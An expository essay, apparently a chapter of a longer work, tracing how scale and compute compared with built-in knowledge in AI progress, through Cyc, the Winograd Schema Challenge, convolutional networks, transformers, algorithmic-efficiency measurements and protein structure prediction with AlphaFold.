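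The change was slow. According to an analysis cited in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), the wider shift to statistics in language research began in 1988, twelve years after Harpy's win. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, a statistical system from 1987, still used Harpy's style of network search, combined with hidden Markov models.

Around 2010, researchers began replacing the part of the model that scores sounds with deep neural networks. They kept the Markov states at first. They also returned to simpler measurements of the sound, because the networks could learn useful features from them. Later systems dropped the Markov model. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a single network that turns sound into text. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts from the internet, without a hand-written pronunciation dictionary.

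### Cyc

Common sense is harder to define and measure than speech recognition, because it includes everything people assume without saying, such as that a dead person stays dead or that water runs out of a tipped glass. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write such knowledge down, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He thought the expert programs of the time failed outside their specialities because they had no general knowledge.

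Cyc's staff, called ontologists, wrote assertions in a logical language. The assertion (isa Rex Dog) states that Rex is a dog, and (genls Dog Mammal) states that all dogs are mammals. A general rule then lets the program conclude that Rex is a mammal:

(implies (and (isa ?X ?A) (genls ?A ?B)) (isa ?X ?B))

Most everyday knowledge has exceptions and depends on context. For example, vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire. The ontologists therefore divided the assertions into "microtheories", each internally consistent, so that a statement could be true in a novel and false elsewhere.

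Lenat expected hand-coding to be a temporary stage. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991), he and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, argued that a program learns more easily the more knowledge it already has. People would enter knowledge until the program had enough to learn mainly by reading, a point they expected it to reach in the mid-1990s. After that, it would make discoveries of its own.

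Learning by reading never replaced entering knowledge by hand. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu estimates that Cyc accumulated about 30 million assertions, took 2,000 person-years of work and cost 200 million dollars, or nearly seven dollars an assertion. Cyc found some commercial and government customers, but it did not become the foundation for other AI systems that Lenat had hoped for. Its owner, Cycorp, published few results on public tests, so outsiders cannot say exactly how much common sense it acquired.

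Lenat defended the approach until his death in 2023. In a paper that year with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he argued that language models are untrustworthy because they cannot show a chain of sound reasoning for their answers, as Cyc can. Like the ring attack in Go, this argument concerns reliability. It gives a reason to want something like Cyc, but it does not support Lenat's original prediction that a machine would need hand-coded knowledge before it could learn from text at all.

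### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a researcher in logic-based AI, proposed a test of common sense in 2011 and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. Each item asks what a pronoun refers to:

*The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.* What is too big?

The answer is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. The two sentences have the same grammatical structure, so a reader has to know that an object fits inside a container only if it is smaller than the container. The designers also tried to exclude items that a program could solve by checking which words often occur together. They named the test after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair of sentences in 1972.

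The best program at a 2016 contest got 58% right, not far above guessing. The main prize required 90%. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google tried a method with no hand-written knowledge. They replaced the ambiguous pronoun in each sentence with each candidate in turn and asked language models which version was more probable. "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big" should score higher than the version in which the suitcase is too big. Their models scored 63.7% on a standard set of 273 items.

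OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge in February 2019. Later that year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported 90.1% in *WinoGrande*, after further training Facebook's language model RoBERTa on tens of thousands of new items that they had paid people to write. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 88.3% without special training for the task. The challenge had been proposed as a replacement for the Turing test, and it was solved within nine years.

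Critics then questioned how well the test measured common sense. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that about 13% of the 273 items could be answered from word associations. OpenAI found 132 of the items in GPT-3's training data, though in a different format, and GPT-3's score was 2.6% lower on the items that OpenAI's overlap check did not flag. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues counted an item as correct only if the model also solved the version with the changed word. Under this rule, the language models they tested did no better than chance when they had not been trained on similar items.

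The models of 2021 may therefore have had less common sense than their scores suggested. Sakaguchi's team had also filtered its new items to remove easy associations, and on these RoBERTa scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people. But the gap shrank as models grew, and in 2023 OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4. Davis and Morgenstern, two of the challenge's original designers, co-wrote a review titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They accepted that programs had passed the test but doubted that this showed human-like common sense.

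The criticisms of the test seriously weaken the claim that a high score proves general common sense. The results still refute a separate claim, that programs would need explicit common-sense knowledge and reasoning to get a high score. This is true even if the test was flawed, because people would then have misjudged what it required. That possibility is also a reason for caution about the next test said to require a missing ingredient.

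### Human knowledge in the training data

The programs that beat the challenge were trained on an enormous amount of human writing. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, published on the blog track of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Anna Rogers argues that they succeeded because of the scale of this writing and not just because of computation. Rogers sees a loophole in Sutton's warning against built-in knowledge, because the warning doesn't cover knowledge that enters through the training data.

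She thinks the analogy with games misled people. A Go program produces its own data, can choose which positions to study, and gets equally reliable information from each, whereas the quality of a text depends on why somebody wrote it.

Developers also choose training text by how much it improves scores on selected benchmarks. Rogers points to these "data ablations" and compares them to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand. Developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern instead. Language has a few common patterns and a very long tail of rare ones, so this covers most cases but misses an unknown number.

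She is right that language models depend on human knowledge, but it matters for forecasts whether designers encode that knowledge or a general method extracts it. Designers encode knowledge when they work out a fact or rule and state it in a form the program can use, as Cyc's ontologists did. A general method extracts knowledge when it finds regularities in material that people produced for their own reasons. For example, a language model can learn about containers from what people wrote online about luggage.

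Some cases fall in between. Jelinek's group was sure that grammar would improve its language models, so in 1987 it commissioned a large collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked by hand. The annotators were local native speakers, not linguists, because Jelinek wanted quantity and expected the errors to cancel out. The thousands of pronoun puzzles in WinoGrande are similar, because people wrote them for machines but didn't have to state the rules that solve them.

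Encoding common sense requires a theory of the subject, but extracting it from text does not. Lenat's project was slow because people had to identify each piece of common sense and find a way to express it. Language models avoided this work by learning from existing text. Human knowledge was indispensable to them, but they are still evidence against the claim that AI had to wait for someone to formalise common sense.

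### When human text runs short

Rogers's objection applies more strongly to the future, because cheaper computation doesn't make people write more. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best use of extra compute is to increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion. Text therefore has to grow with the square root of compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the text must grow about 2.2-fold (√5) a year.

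Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens that year. If training sets grow 2.2 times a year, they would go from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in less than four years. Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times, but the benefit fades after about four passes.

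Developers can also have models write more text. Rogers replies that such synthetic text solves nothing, because the model that writes it depends on the same human knowledge. Information theory partly supports her. If a model learns about the world only from a body of text, its output cannot contain more information about the world than that text did. It cannot report an event or describe a dialect that is missing from the text. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models trains only on the output of the previous one, rare cases disappear first. Other researchers found that the damage largely stops if developers keep the original human text and add the synthetic text to it.

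But the information limit applies to facts, not to drawing conclusions from them. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet AlphaZero needed 44 million games to reach its strength. Synthetic data can help in the same way wherever a program can check the result. For example, a model can write twenty solutions to a programming problem, run them all, and train on those that pass the tests, which add information that the model's own text did not contain.

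Rogers says that dependence on people is unavoidable where human knowledge is a large part of what a system models, as opposed to only physics or abstract logic. A shortage of human text therefore need not stop general methods from improving with compute in mathematics and programming. For law, customs, current events or what a particular customer means, her view implies that progress will depend on people continuing to supply good information, and she wants developers to acknowledge and reward them for it. Forecasts that extrapolate from compute alone will probably be too optimistic about these areas.

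Even where checking is possible, someone has to set the problems and write the checks. Rogers cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that the reinforcement learning now applied to language models after their initial training takes more knowledge engineering than the initial training did. If developers have to build separate problems and checks for every skill, they will face a milder version of Lenat's problem. They will not have to write down the answers, but they will still have to decide what the system should practise and how to tell when it has succeeded.

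## Convolutional networks and transformers

AlphaGo used a convolutional network, and the language models that passed the Winograd Schema Challenge were transformers. People had to invent both designs before anyone could scale them. Someone who thinks AI lacks an ingredient today can fairly reply that it once lacked these two. Convolution is an especially good example, because it came from research on the brain and most of the field neglected it for about twenty years.

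### From the visual cortex to AlexNet

Around 1960, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge or bar only at a particular angle and position in the field of view. Complex cells also preferred a particular angle but tolerated some change in position. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that detect the same angle at neighbouring positions.

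In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, a researcher at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this scheme into a neural network called the neocognitron. Layers that detected a pattern at an exact place alternated with layers that responded if the pattern appeared anywhere nearby. The network learned without labels, by strengthening the connections of whichever units responded most strongly.

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs kept the local detectors but trained the network with backpropagation instead, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the network's error and adjusts it accordingly. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain learns this way. The network trained for three days on 7,291 handwritten digits from American postal codes and then misread 5% of new ones.

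Its first layer shows how much convolution saves. The input was a 16 × 16 pixel image, or 256 numbers, and the layer had 768 units.

- If every unit received every pixel, the layer would need 256 × 768 = 196,608 weights (the adjustable strengths of the connections).
- LeCun's team connected each unit only to a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, which needs 25 × 768 = 19,200 weights.
- The units formed 12 groups of 64. All the units in a group looked for the same pattern at different places, so they shared the same 25 weights. That leaves 12 × 25 = 300 weights.

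Each unit also had its own bias, a single adjustable number, which adds 768 to the count in all three cases. With weight sharing, a stroke in one corner of a training image helps the network detect the same stroke everywhere else, so it needs fewer examples. The designers have to assume that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Walton's dissertation, *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, gives the QR code as an example where the first assumption fails, because neighbouring squares don't help to predict one another.

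Companies used convolutional networks in the 1990s, but most computer-vision researchers kept designing features by hand. That changed in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest for classifying photographs with a convolutional network called AlexNet. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, roughly 6,000 times as many as LeCun's 1989 network. The team trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs in less than a week, using two graphics processors made for gaming. They had added several newer techniques, but the central idea was more than thirty years old.

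Anyone who said in 1990 that machine vision needed a neglected, brain-inspired idea was therefore right. But the idea was already in print, and researchers lacked the compute and labelled photographs to make it work. Searching longer for a missing principle of vision would not have produced AlexNet much sooner, but cheaper processors and a larger data set would have. In that respect the history of convolution supports Moravec's view over McCarthy's. It also supports borrowing loosely from the brain, since later networks kept the brain-inspired layout but dropped Fukushima's learning rule. People remember convolution because it worked, so we can't use it to estimate what share of neglected ideas will also work.

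### Attention and recurrent networks

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. Until then the leading language models were recurrent networks, usually of a type called long short-term memory (LSTM). Trinh and Le's 2018 Winograd models were still LSTMs.

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word. It can't process the thousandth word until it has the summary from the 999th. Although a graphics processor can do thousands of calculations at once, it has to do these thousand steps in order. It can process many texts in parallel, but that doesn't reduce the number of sequential steps for each text.

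For each word, a transformer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values, without keeping a running summary. If the queries, keys and values of all the words are stacked into the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the result is softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*, where *d* is the length of a key and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights.

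In the sentence about the trophy that doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, suppose the query for "it" scores 3 against the key for "trophy" and 1 against the key for "suitcase", after the division by √*d*. If we ignore the other words, softmax gives "trophy" an attention weight of e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88, and "suitcase" a weight of 0.12. The network's new description of "it" then comes mostly from "trophy". Training sets the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody programs these scores.

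Within a layer, the calculation for one word doesn't depend on the result for the word before it. During training, the processor can therefore handle every position in a text at once using a few large matrix multiplications, the kind of work it does best. *ConvNets vs. Transformers* (2021) credits this parallelism with greatly improving training efficiency over recurrent models. The advantage is smaller when a finished model writes text, because it has to produce each word before it can calculate the next. Another drawback of attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 1,000 words needs about a million comparisons in each attention step.

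The transformer fits Sutton's argument fairly well. It has less built-in structure than a recurrent network, because any word can directly influence any other, and it uses available hardware more effectively for learning. But it was also a new idea that researchers had to think of, not an old one the field had neglected.

### Vision transformers

A transformer assumes so little about its input that it can also process images. Comparing every pixel with every other would take too much computation, about 2.5 billion comparisons for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and treated the patches as words. The same image then has 196 patches and needs about 38,000 comparisons. Apart from the cutting and a later adjustment for image size, they gave the network no information about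 the two dimensions of a picture, so it had to learn which patches were neighbours.

They compared these vision transformers with ResNets, or residual convolutional networks, a type that AlphaGo Zero also used. The ResNets did better when both were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but the transformers overtook them with larger collections of 14 million and 303 million images. The researchers also trained on random subsets of the largest collection. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that needed a similar amount of computation on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more.

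When trained on all 303 million images, the transformers needed between a quarter and half as much compute as the convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, hardware progress would take two to four years to provide the same saving. The team summed up the result as "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

The trained networks had partly learned the spatial structure that the designers left out. Each patch has a learned label for its position, and patches that were close together or in the same row or column ended up with similar labels. Supplying labels with the two dimensions built in did not improve accuracy. Some parts of the early layers attended only to nearby patches, much as convolution does. Locality may therefore be necessary for recognising images, but a network can learn it from enough data.

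Improved designs made convolutional networks competitive with vision transformers after many researchers had concluded that convolution had reached its limit. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states that vision transformers scale better than convolutional networks and outperform ResNets by a significant margin on large data sets. But ResNets dated from 2015, and designers had learned a good deal since then. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined improvements that others had studied separately into ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network that competed well with the best vision transformers of its kind.

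Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then trained a convolutional network with a similar compute budget. They trained NFNet, a 2021 design, on about 4 billion labelled images without changing its architecture. After further training on ImageNet, its accuracy was close to that of three vision transformers from other papers.

| Model | Design | First training stage, thousand TPU core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
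|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

The comparison is not exact, because the hours for the transformers are estimates, the transformers were trained on an earlier collection of about 3 billion images, and NFNet's developers had optimised it for the chip in question. Smith and colleagues still say their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed network. By "sensibly designed" they mean that the network can represent complicated functions and that the error signal stays stable as it passes back through the layers. Researchers spent decades learning how to meet the second condition, so "sensibly designed" includes much of the human ingenuity that Brooks wants people to count.

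Results from 2025 and 2026 do not show that either type of network is better in general. For *nnFoundation* (2026), researchers trained both types on three-dimensional medical scans. Transformers improved greatly with size while convolutional networks hardly did, so the researchers released a large transformer and a smaller convolutional network, which have different strengths. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) found that, for microscope images of cells, earlier training on other images could matter more than the network's design. The best single network with such training was still convolutional.

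At the largest scale, developers tend to choose transformers. The main model in *DINOv3* (2025) is a vision transformer with about 7 billion weights, trained on 1.689 billion Instagram images according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). Its developers then trained smaller networks, including several ConvNeXts, to imitate it. Convolution was the only practical way to get good image recognition in 2012, but it is now one of two workable choices. Its built-in assumptions help most where data or computing power is limited.

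### Measuring the gain from a design

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over earlier designs at 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That estimate assumes the gain is the same for models of every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead measured how the gain changes with compute.

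They began with ablations like Wu's tests of KataGo, changing one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million weights. For each older component, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Loss is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

| Change from older to newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
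| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the rule for adjusting weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the function applied inside each block | 1.17 |
| Choice of schedule for reducing the size of adjustments during training | Less than 1.05 |

The gains also overlapped. When the team replaced four components of the modern transformer with their older versions at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. An ablation can therefore make a component look more important than it was when people first added it.

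At this small scale, all the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test would bring the total to about 76-fold. Yet an earlier analysis of hundreds of models estimated a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the difference comes from a few changes whose benefit grows with scale.

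### Two curves with different slopes

Suppose researchers compare an old design with a new one. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because no model can predict text perfectly, so they look only at the excess above that minimum. With *C* as training compute in arithmetic operations, the excess loss follows these curves:

- Old design: 2 × (*C*/10¹⁸)^−0.06
- New design: 2 × (*C*/10¹⁸)^−0.08

The curves meet at 10¹⁸ operations, and the new one falls more steeply.

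| Compute | Excess loss, old design | Excess loss, new design | Compute the old design needs to match the new one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 3.03 | 3.48 | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| 10²¹ | 1.32 | 1.15 | 10²² | 10 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.87 | 0.66 | 10²⁶ | 100 |

For a team with 10¹⁵ operations, the new design wastes nine tenths of the compute. It makes no difference at 10¹⁸ operations, and at 10²⁴ it performs as well as the old design would with 100 times the compute. The gain grows as *C* to the power 0.08/0.06 − 1, or one third, so it increases tenfold whenever compute increases a thousandfold.

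The scaling curves of real designs sometimes cross in this way. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compared CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. For the same compute, MaMMUT made fewer errors than CLIP only above a threshold between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves of the same form to LSTMs and transformers with up to 29 million weights. The exponents were −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the modern transformer, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The refinements since 2017 hardly changed the slope, since a transformer with the older components had an exponent of −0.089.

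They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that replacing the LSTM with a transformer gives a 352-fold gain. A further factor of 3.7 comes from DeepMind's rule for balancing model size and training text, which replaced earlier advice that had favoured larger models. With smaller changes included, the total gain is 3,360-fold. The transformer and DeepMind's rule account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, which summarises an earlier version of the paper, gave 91% for the larger budgets of 2025.

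A 352-fold gain equals about 8.5 doublings of compute, which would take 17 years if compute per dollar doubled every two years and budgets stayed the same. At the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports for leading language models, it would take less than four years. The transformer therefore helped language processing far more than Go knowledge helped KataGo, and a forecaster who said in 2016 that language processing still lacked an important ingredient had a good case. But the gain is only about a hundredth of the 33,000-fold gain needed for a thirty-year delay.

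These figures depend on a long extrapolation, from about 10¹⁷ operations to more than 10²². If the true difference between the exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. On the other hand, a compute-equivalent gain counts only operations, so it leaves out the time transformers save by using parallel hardware.

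The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger transformers appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Past growth measured this way doesn't mean that researchers are still finding equally valuable ideas.

Better data also contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of published model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Improvements in data gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 from improvements in models. All the designs were transformers, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs. They also caution that many changes to the models helped keep very large training runs stable, which brings little benefit in a small run.

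### Old ideas and small tests

Researchers have tested most neglected ideas only at small scale. A university group that works on local learning rules or predictive coding can rarely afford to train a network as large as the ones companies train. If such an idea loses to a transformer at 10¹⁵ operations, the example with the two curves shows why it might still win at 10²⁴. Gundlach and colleagues say that such algorithms may exist.

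Hardware can also hold an idea back. Dosovitskiy and colleagues mention several forms of image attention that were efficient in theory but that nobody had scaled up effectively, because available chips handled their irregular calculations poorly. An advocate of a neglected ingredient can reasonably say that the field has tested which ideas suit graphics processors, and that these are not necessarily the best ones.

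But a success in a small test is just as hard to interpret as a failure. In the vision experiments, convolution helped with 9 million images and hurt with 90 million. Dosovitskiy's team also built hybrids, with a convolutional network in front of a transformer, and these did slightly better than pure transformers at small compute budgets but not at large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a similar finding for training text, where careful filtering improves small models but harms models trained with enough compute. Good results from small brain-inspired systems, such as the puzzle-solving Hierarchical Reasoning Model, are therefore weak evidence that larger systems need the same mechanisms.

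Advocates can train a network at several sizes and check whether its disadvantage shrinks as compute grows, rather than appeal to tests that nobody has run. This doesn't take a company's budget, since Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors. If the gap narrows, that is a good reason to pay for a larger test. If it stays constant or widens, the claim that the idea will succeed at scale has little support.

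The transformer's advantage was visible even in small tests. With its older components, it was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations. The fitted curves for the modern transformer and the LSTM cross at around 10¹³ operations, far below the scale at which anyone would compare language models. Other ideas may pull ahead only at larger scales, but the compute available for an ordinary experiment keeps growing and will eventually pass many of those crossing points. Forethought argues that strongly scale-dependent ideas therefore become harder to miss. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but researchers would still notice.

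Researchers cannot yet predict which designs will improve in this way. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that researchers still match architectures to data largely by trial and error, and have no precise way to describe how two designs differ except by testing them. Cheaper compute makes each trial more informative, so it helps people find useful neglected ideas as well as scale up existing methods.

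## Predicting protein structure

Protein structure prediction is the best-known success for built-in knowledge of a subject. DeepMind had removed human Go knowledge from AlphaGo Zero, but it designed AlphaFold 2 around facts about geometry and evolution. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than any competitor.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The task is to predict the position of every atom from the order of the residues. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an open problem for more than 50 years. Biologists know billions of protein sequences, but determining a single structure takes months or years of laboratory work, and at the time they had done it for only about 100,000 different proteins.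 *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered just 17% of the residues in human proteins.

That is far less data than the millions of games and images in the earlier cases. A program can't collect protein structures through self-play either, because no quick calculation shows whether a predicted shape is right.

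### How AlphaFold 2 works

Most earlier programs either simulated the physical forces in the molecule or looked for clues in evolution. Simulation took too much computation even for moderately large proteins. The evolutionary approach relied on mutations that tend to occur together. Suppose two residues touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may stop working unless another mutation makes its neighbour smaller, so over time the two positions tend to change together. A program can look for such pairs in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one row for each related protein and one column for each position in the chain.

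AlphaFold 2 starts from an alignment and, where available, the known structures of a few related proteins. Its main part consists of 48 blocks that repeatedly update two tables, the alignment and a pair table. The pair table has a cell for every pair of residues, with a list of numbers that describes how the two are related. Each block also passes information between the tables. During training, the team hid some entries in the alignment and had the network fill them in, so it learned which correlations were useful without being told which to look for.

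The pair table is where geometry comes in. If residues A and B are 5 ångströms apart (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide) and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. A program that predicted each distance separately could easily break this rule, and then no three-dimensional shape would fit its predictions. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates the cell for residues *i* and *j* using their cells with every third residue *k*. Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*, write one version of this update, called triangle multiplication, as

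Σₖ *Az*ᵢₖ ⊙ *Bz*ⱼₖ

where *z*ᵢₖ is the list of numbers for residues *i* and *k*, *A* and *B* are matrices of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A protein with 384 residues has about 147,000 cells, so one update combines about 57 million triangles. Another version, triangle attention, uses attention weights to decide which third residues matter most. Neither version forces the distances to be consistent. They bring the three sides of each triangle together, and the network has to learn from examples what to do with them.

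The last part, the structure module, turns the pair table into atom positions. It treats each residue as a rigid body with a position and an orientation, and moves each body relative to its own orientation. Rotating the whole protein rotates the predicted positions in the same way, so the network doesn't have to learn that a rotated protein is still the same protein.

The designers chose not to enforce another fact, that neighbouring residues are bonded together. The structure module often breaks the chain while it works, because this lets it correct all parts of the protein at once. A penalty late in training discourages broken chains, and a final adjustment using a model of physical forces repairs the remaining ones. This adjustment makes the structure chemically plausible but no more accurate.

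To get more training data, the team also used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of the examples from these predictions and one quarter from experiments. Jumper and colleagues report that this improved accuracy considerably.

### Which parts mattered

Every two years, researchers test their prediction programs in CASP, a blind contest using structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. AlphaFold 2 did not need an extraordinary amount of compute. Its training ran for about eleven days on 128 TPU cores, whereas AlphaZero had used 5,000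 TPUs just to generate its games.

Jumper and colleagues removed components one at a time, as Wu did with KataGo, and found that many different mechanisms contributed to the accuracy. They measured the effect of the alignments most clearly, by rerunning the CASP14 proteins without two large sequence databases, which include proteins from soil and sea samples. The average score fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale that measures how many residues are close to their true positions. Leaving out only one of the databases lowered the average by less than a point. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy falls substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and adding sequences beyond about 100 helps little.

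The triangle updates partly duplicate each other. A network with only triangle multiplication or only triangle attention still predicted structures very accurately, though using both was better. The rotating rigid bodies seem to have mattered least. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) recall in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that removing most of the structure module's complexity had only a modest effect. Like Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, these tests may mismeasure how much a part originally contributed.

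AlphaFold 2 is a counterexample to a strict reading of Sutton, since its designers built in knowledge of the domain and beat competitors who had not used it as well. Jumper and colleagues say that physical and geometric biases let the network learn "far more efficiently" from limited data. But the designers built in facts about space and evolution rather than a theory of how proteins fold. For example, the network forms hydrogen bonds correctly without a formula for scoring them. It also replaced the hand-made procedures that earlier programs used to turn predicted distances into a structure, so in that respect it relied more on learning than its rivals did.

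### What later designers removed

In 2022 researchers at Meta released ESMFold, which replaces the alignment with a language model trained on protein sequences. The language model picks up much of what an alignment would show about a protein's relatives by learning to fill in hidden residues. ESMFold keeps AlphaFold 2's pair table and triangle updates, and is about ten times faster. It is similarly accurate on proteins whose sequences the language model predicts well, but less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

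AlphaFold 3 was designed to predict how proteins bind to DNA, RNA, drugs and other molecules. Rigid bodies designed for amino acids don't suit all of these molecules, so the designers replaced the structure module with a diffusion model. During training, this model receives atom positions with random noise added and learns to recover the true ones. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The model contains no rule about rotation, and the designers rotate the training examples at random instead. They also cut the processing of alignments to four small blocks, but kept 48 blocks that work on the pair table, including the triangle updates.

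AlphaFold 3 predicts protein structures more accurately than the last version of AlphaFold 2, but its diffusion model introduced new errors. It sometimes predicts a compact shape for a part of the protein that has no fixed structure. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this error by adding predictions from the AlphaFold 2 family to the training data. The model also gets the handedness of some molecules wrong, so that part of the predicted molecule is a mirror image of the real one. This happened in 4.4% of cases in a test on small molecules bound to proteins.

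In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Apple went furthest, removing the alignments, the pair table, the triangle updates and the built-in treatment of rotation. Their model consists mostly of standard transformer blocks, trained on randomly rotated structures to turn noise into atom positions. They compared it with earlier systems on 183 proteins from the CAMEO22 benchmark and 70 from CASP14. The table gives average TM-scores, where 1 means a perfect match of the overall shape.

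| Model | Alignments | Triangle updates | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold's general-purpose design comes within 3% of AlphaFold 2 on CAMEO22 but remains 15% behind on the harder CASP14 proteins. Making the model thirty times larger, and training the largest version on about four times as many structures, closed a little under half of the CASP14 gap.

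ESMFold and SimpleFold use language models from the same family and score about the same, although only ESMFold has triangle updates. This suggests that AlphaFold 2 owes more of its lead to alignments than to triangle updates. The comparison is loose because the two systems also differ in size, training method and data. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute AlphaFold 2's steady performance on CASP14 to its use of known related structures and to being trained directly to predict one correct answer.

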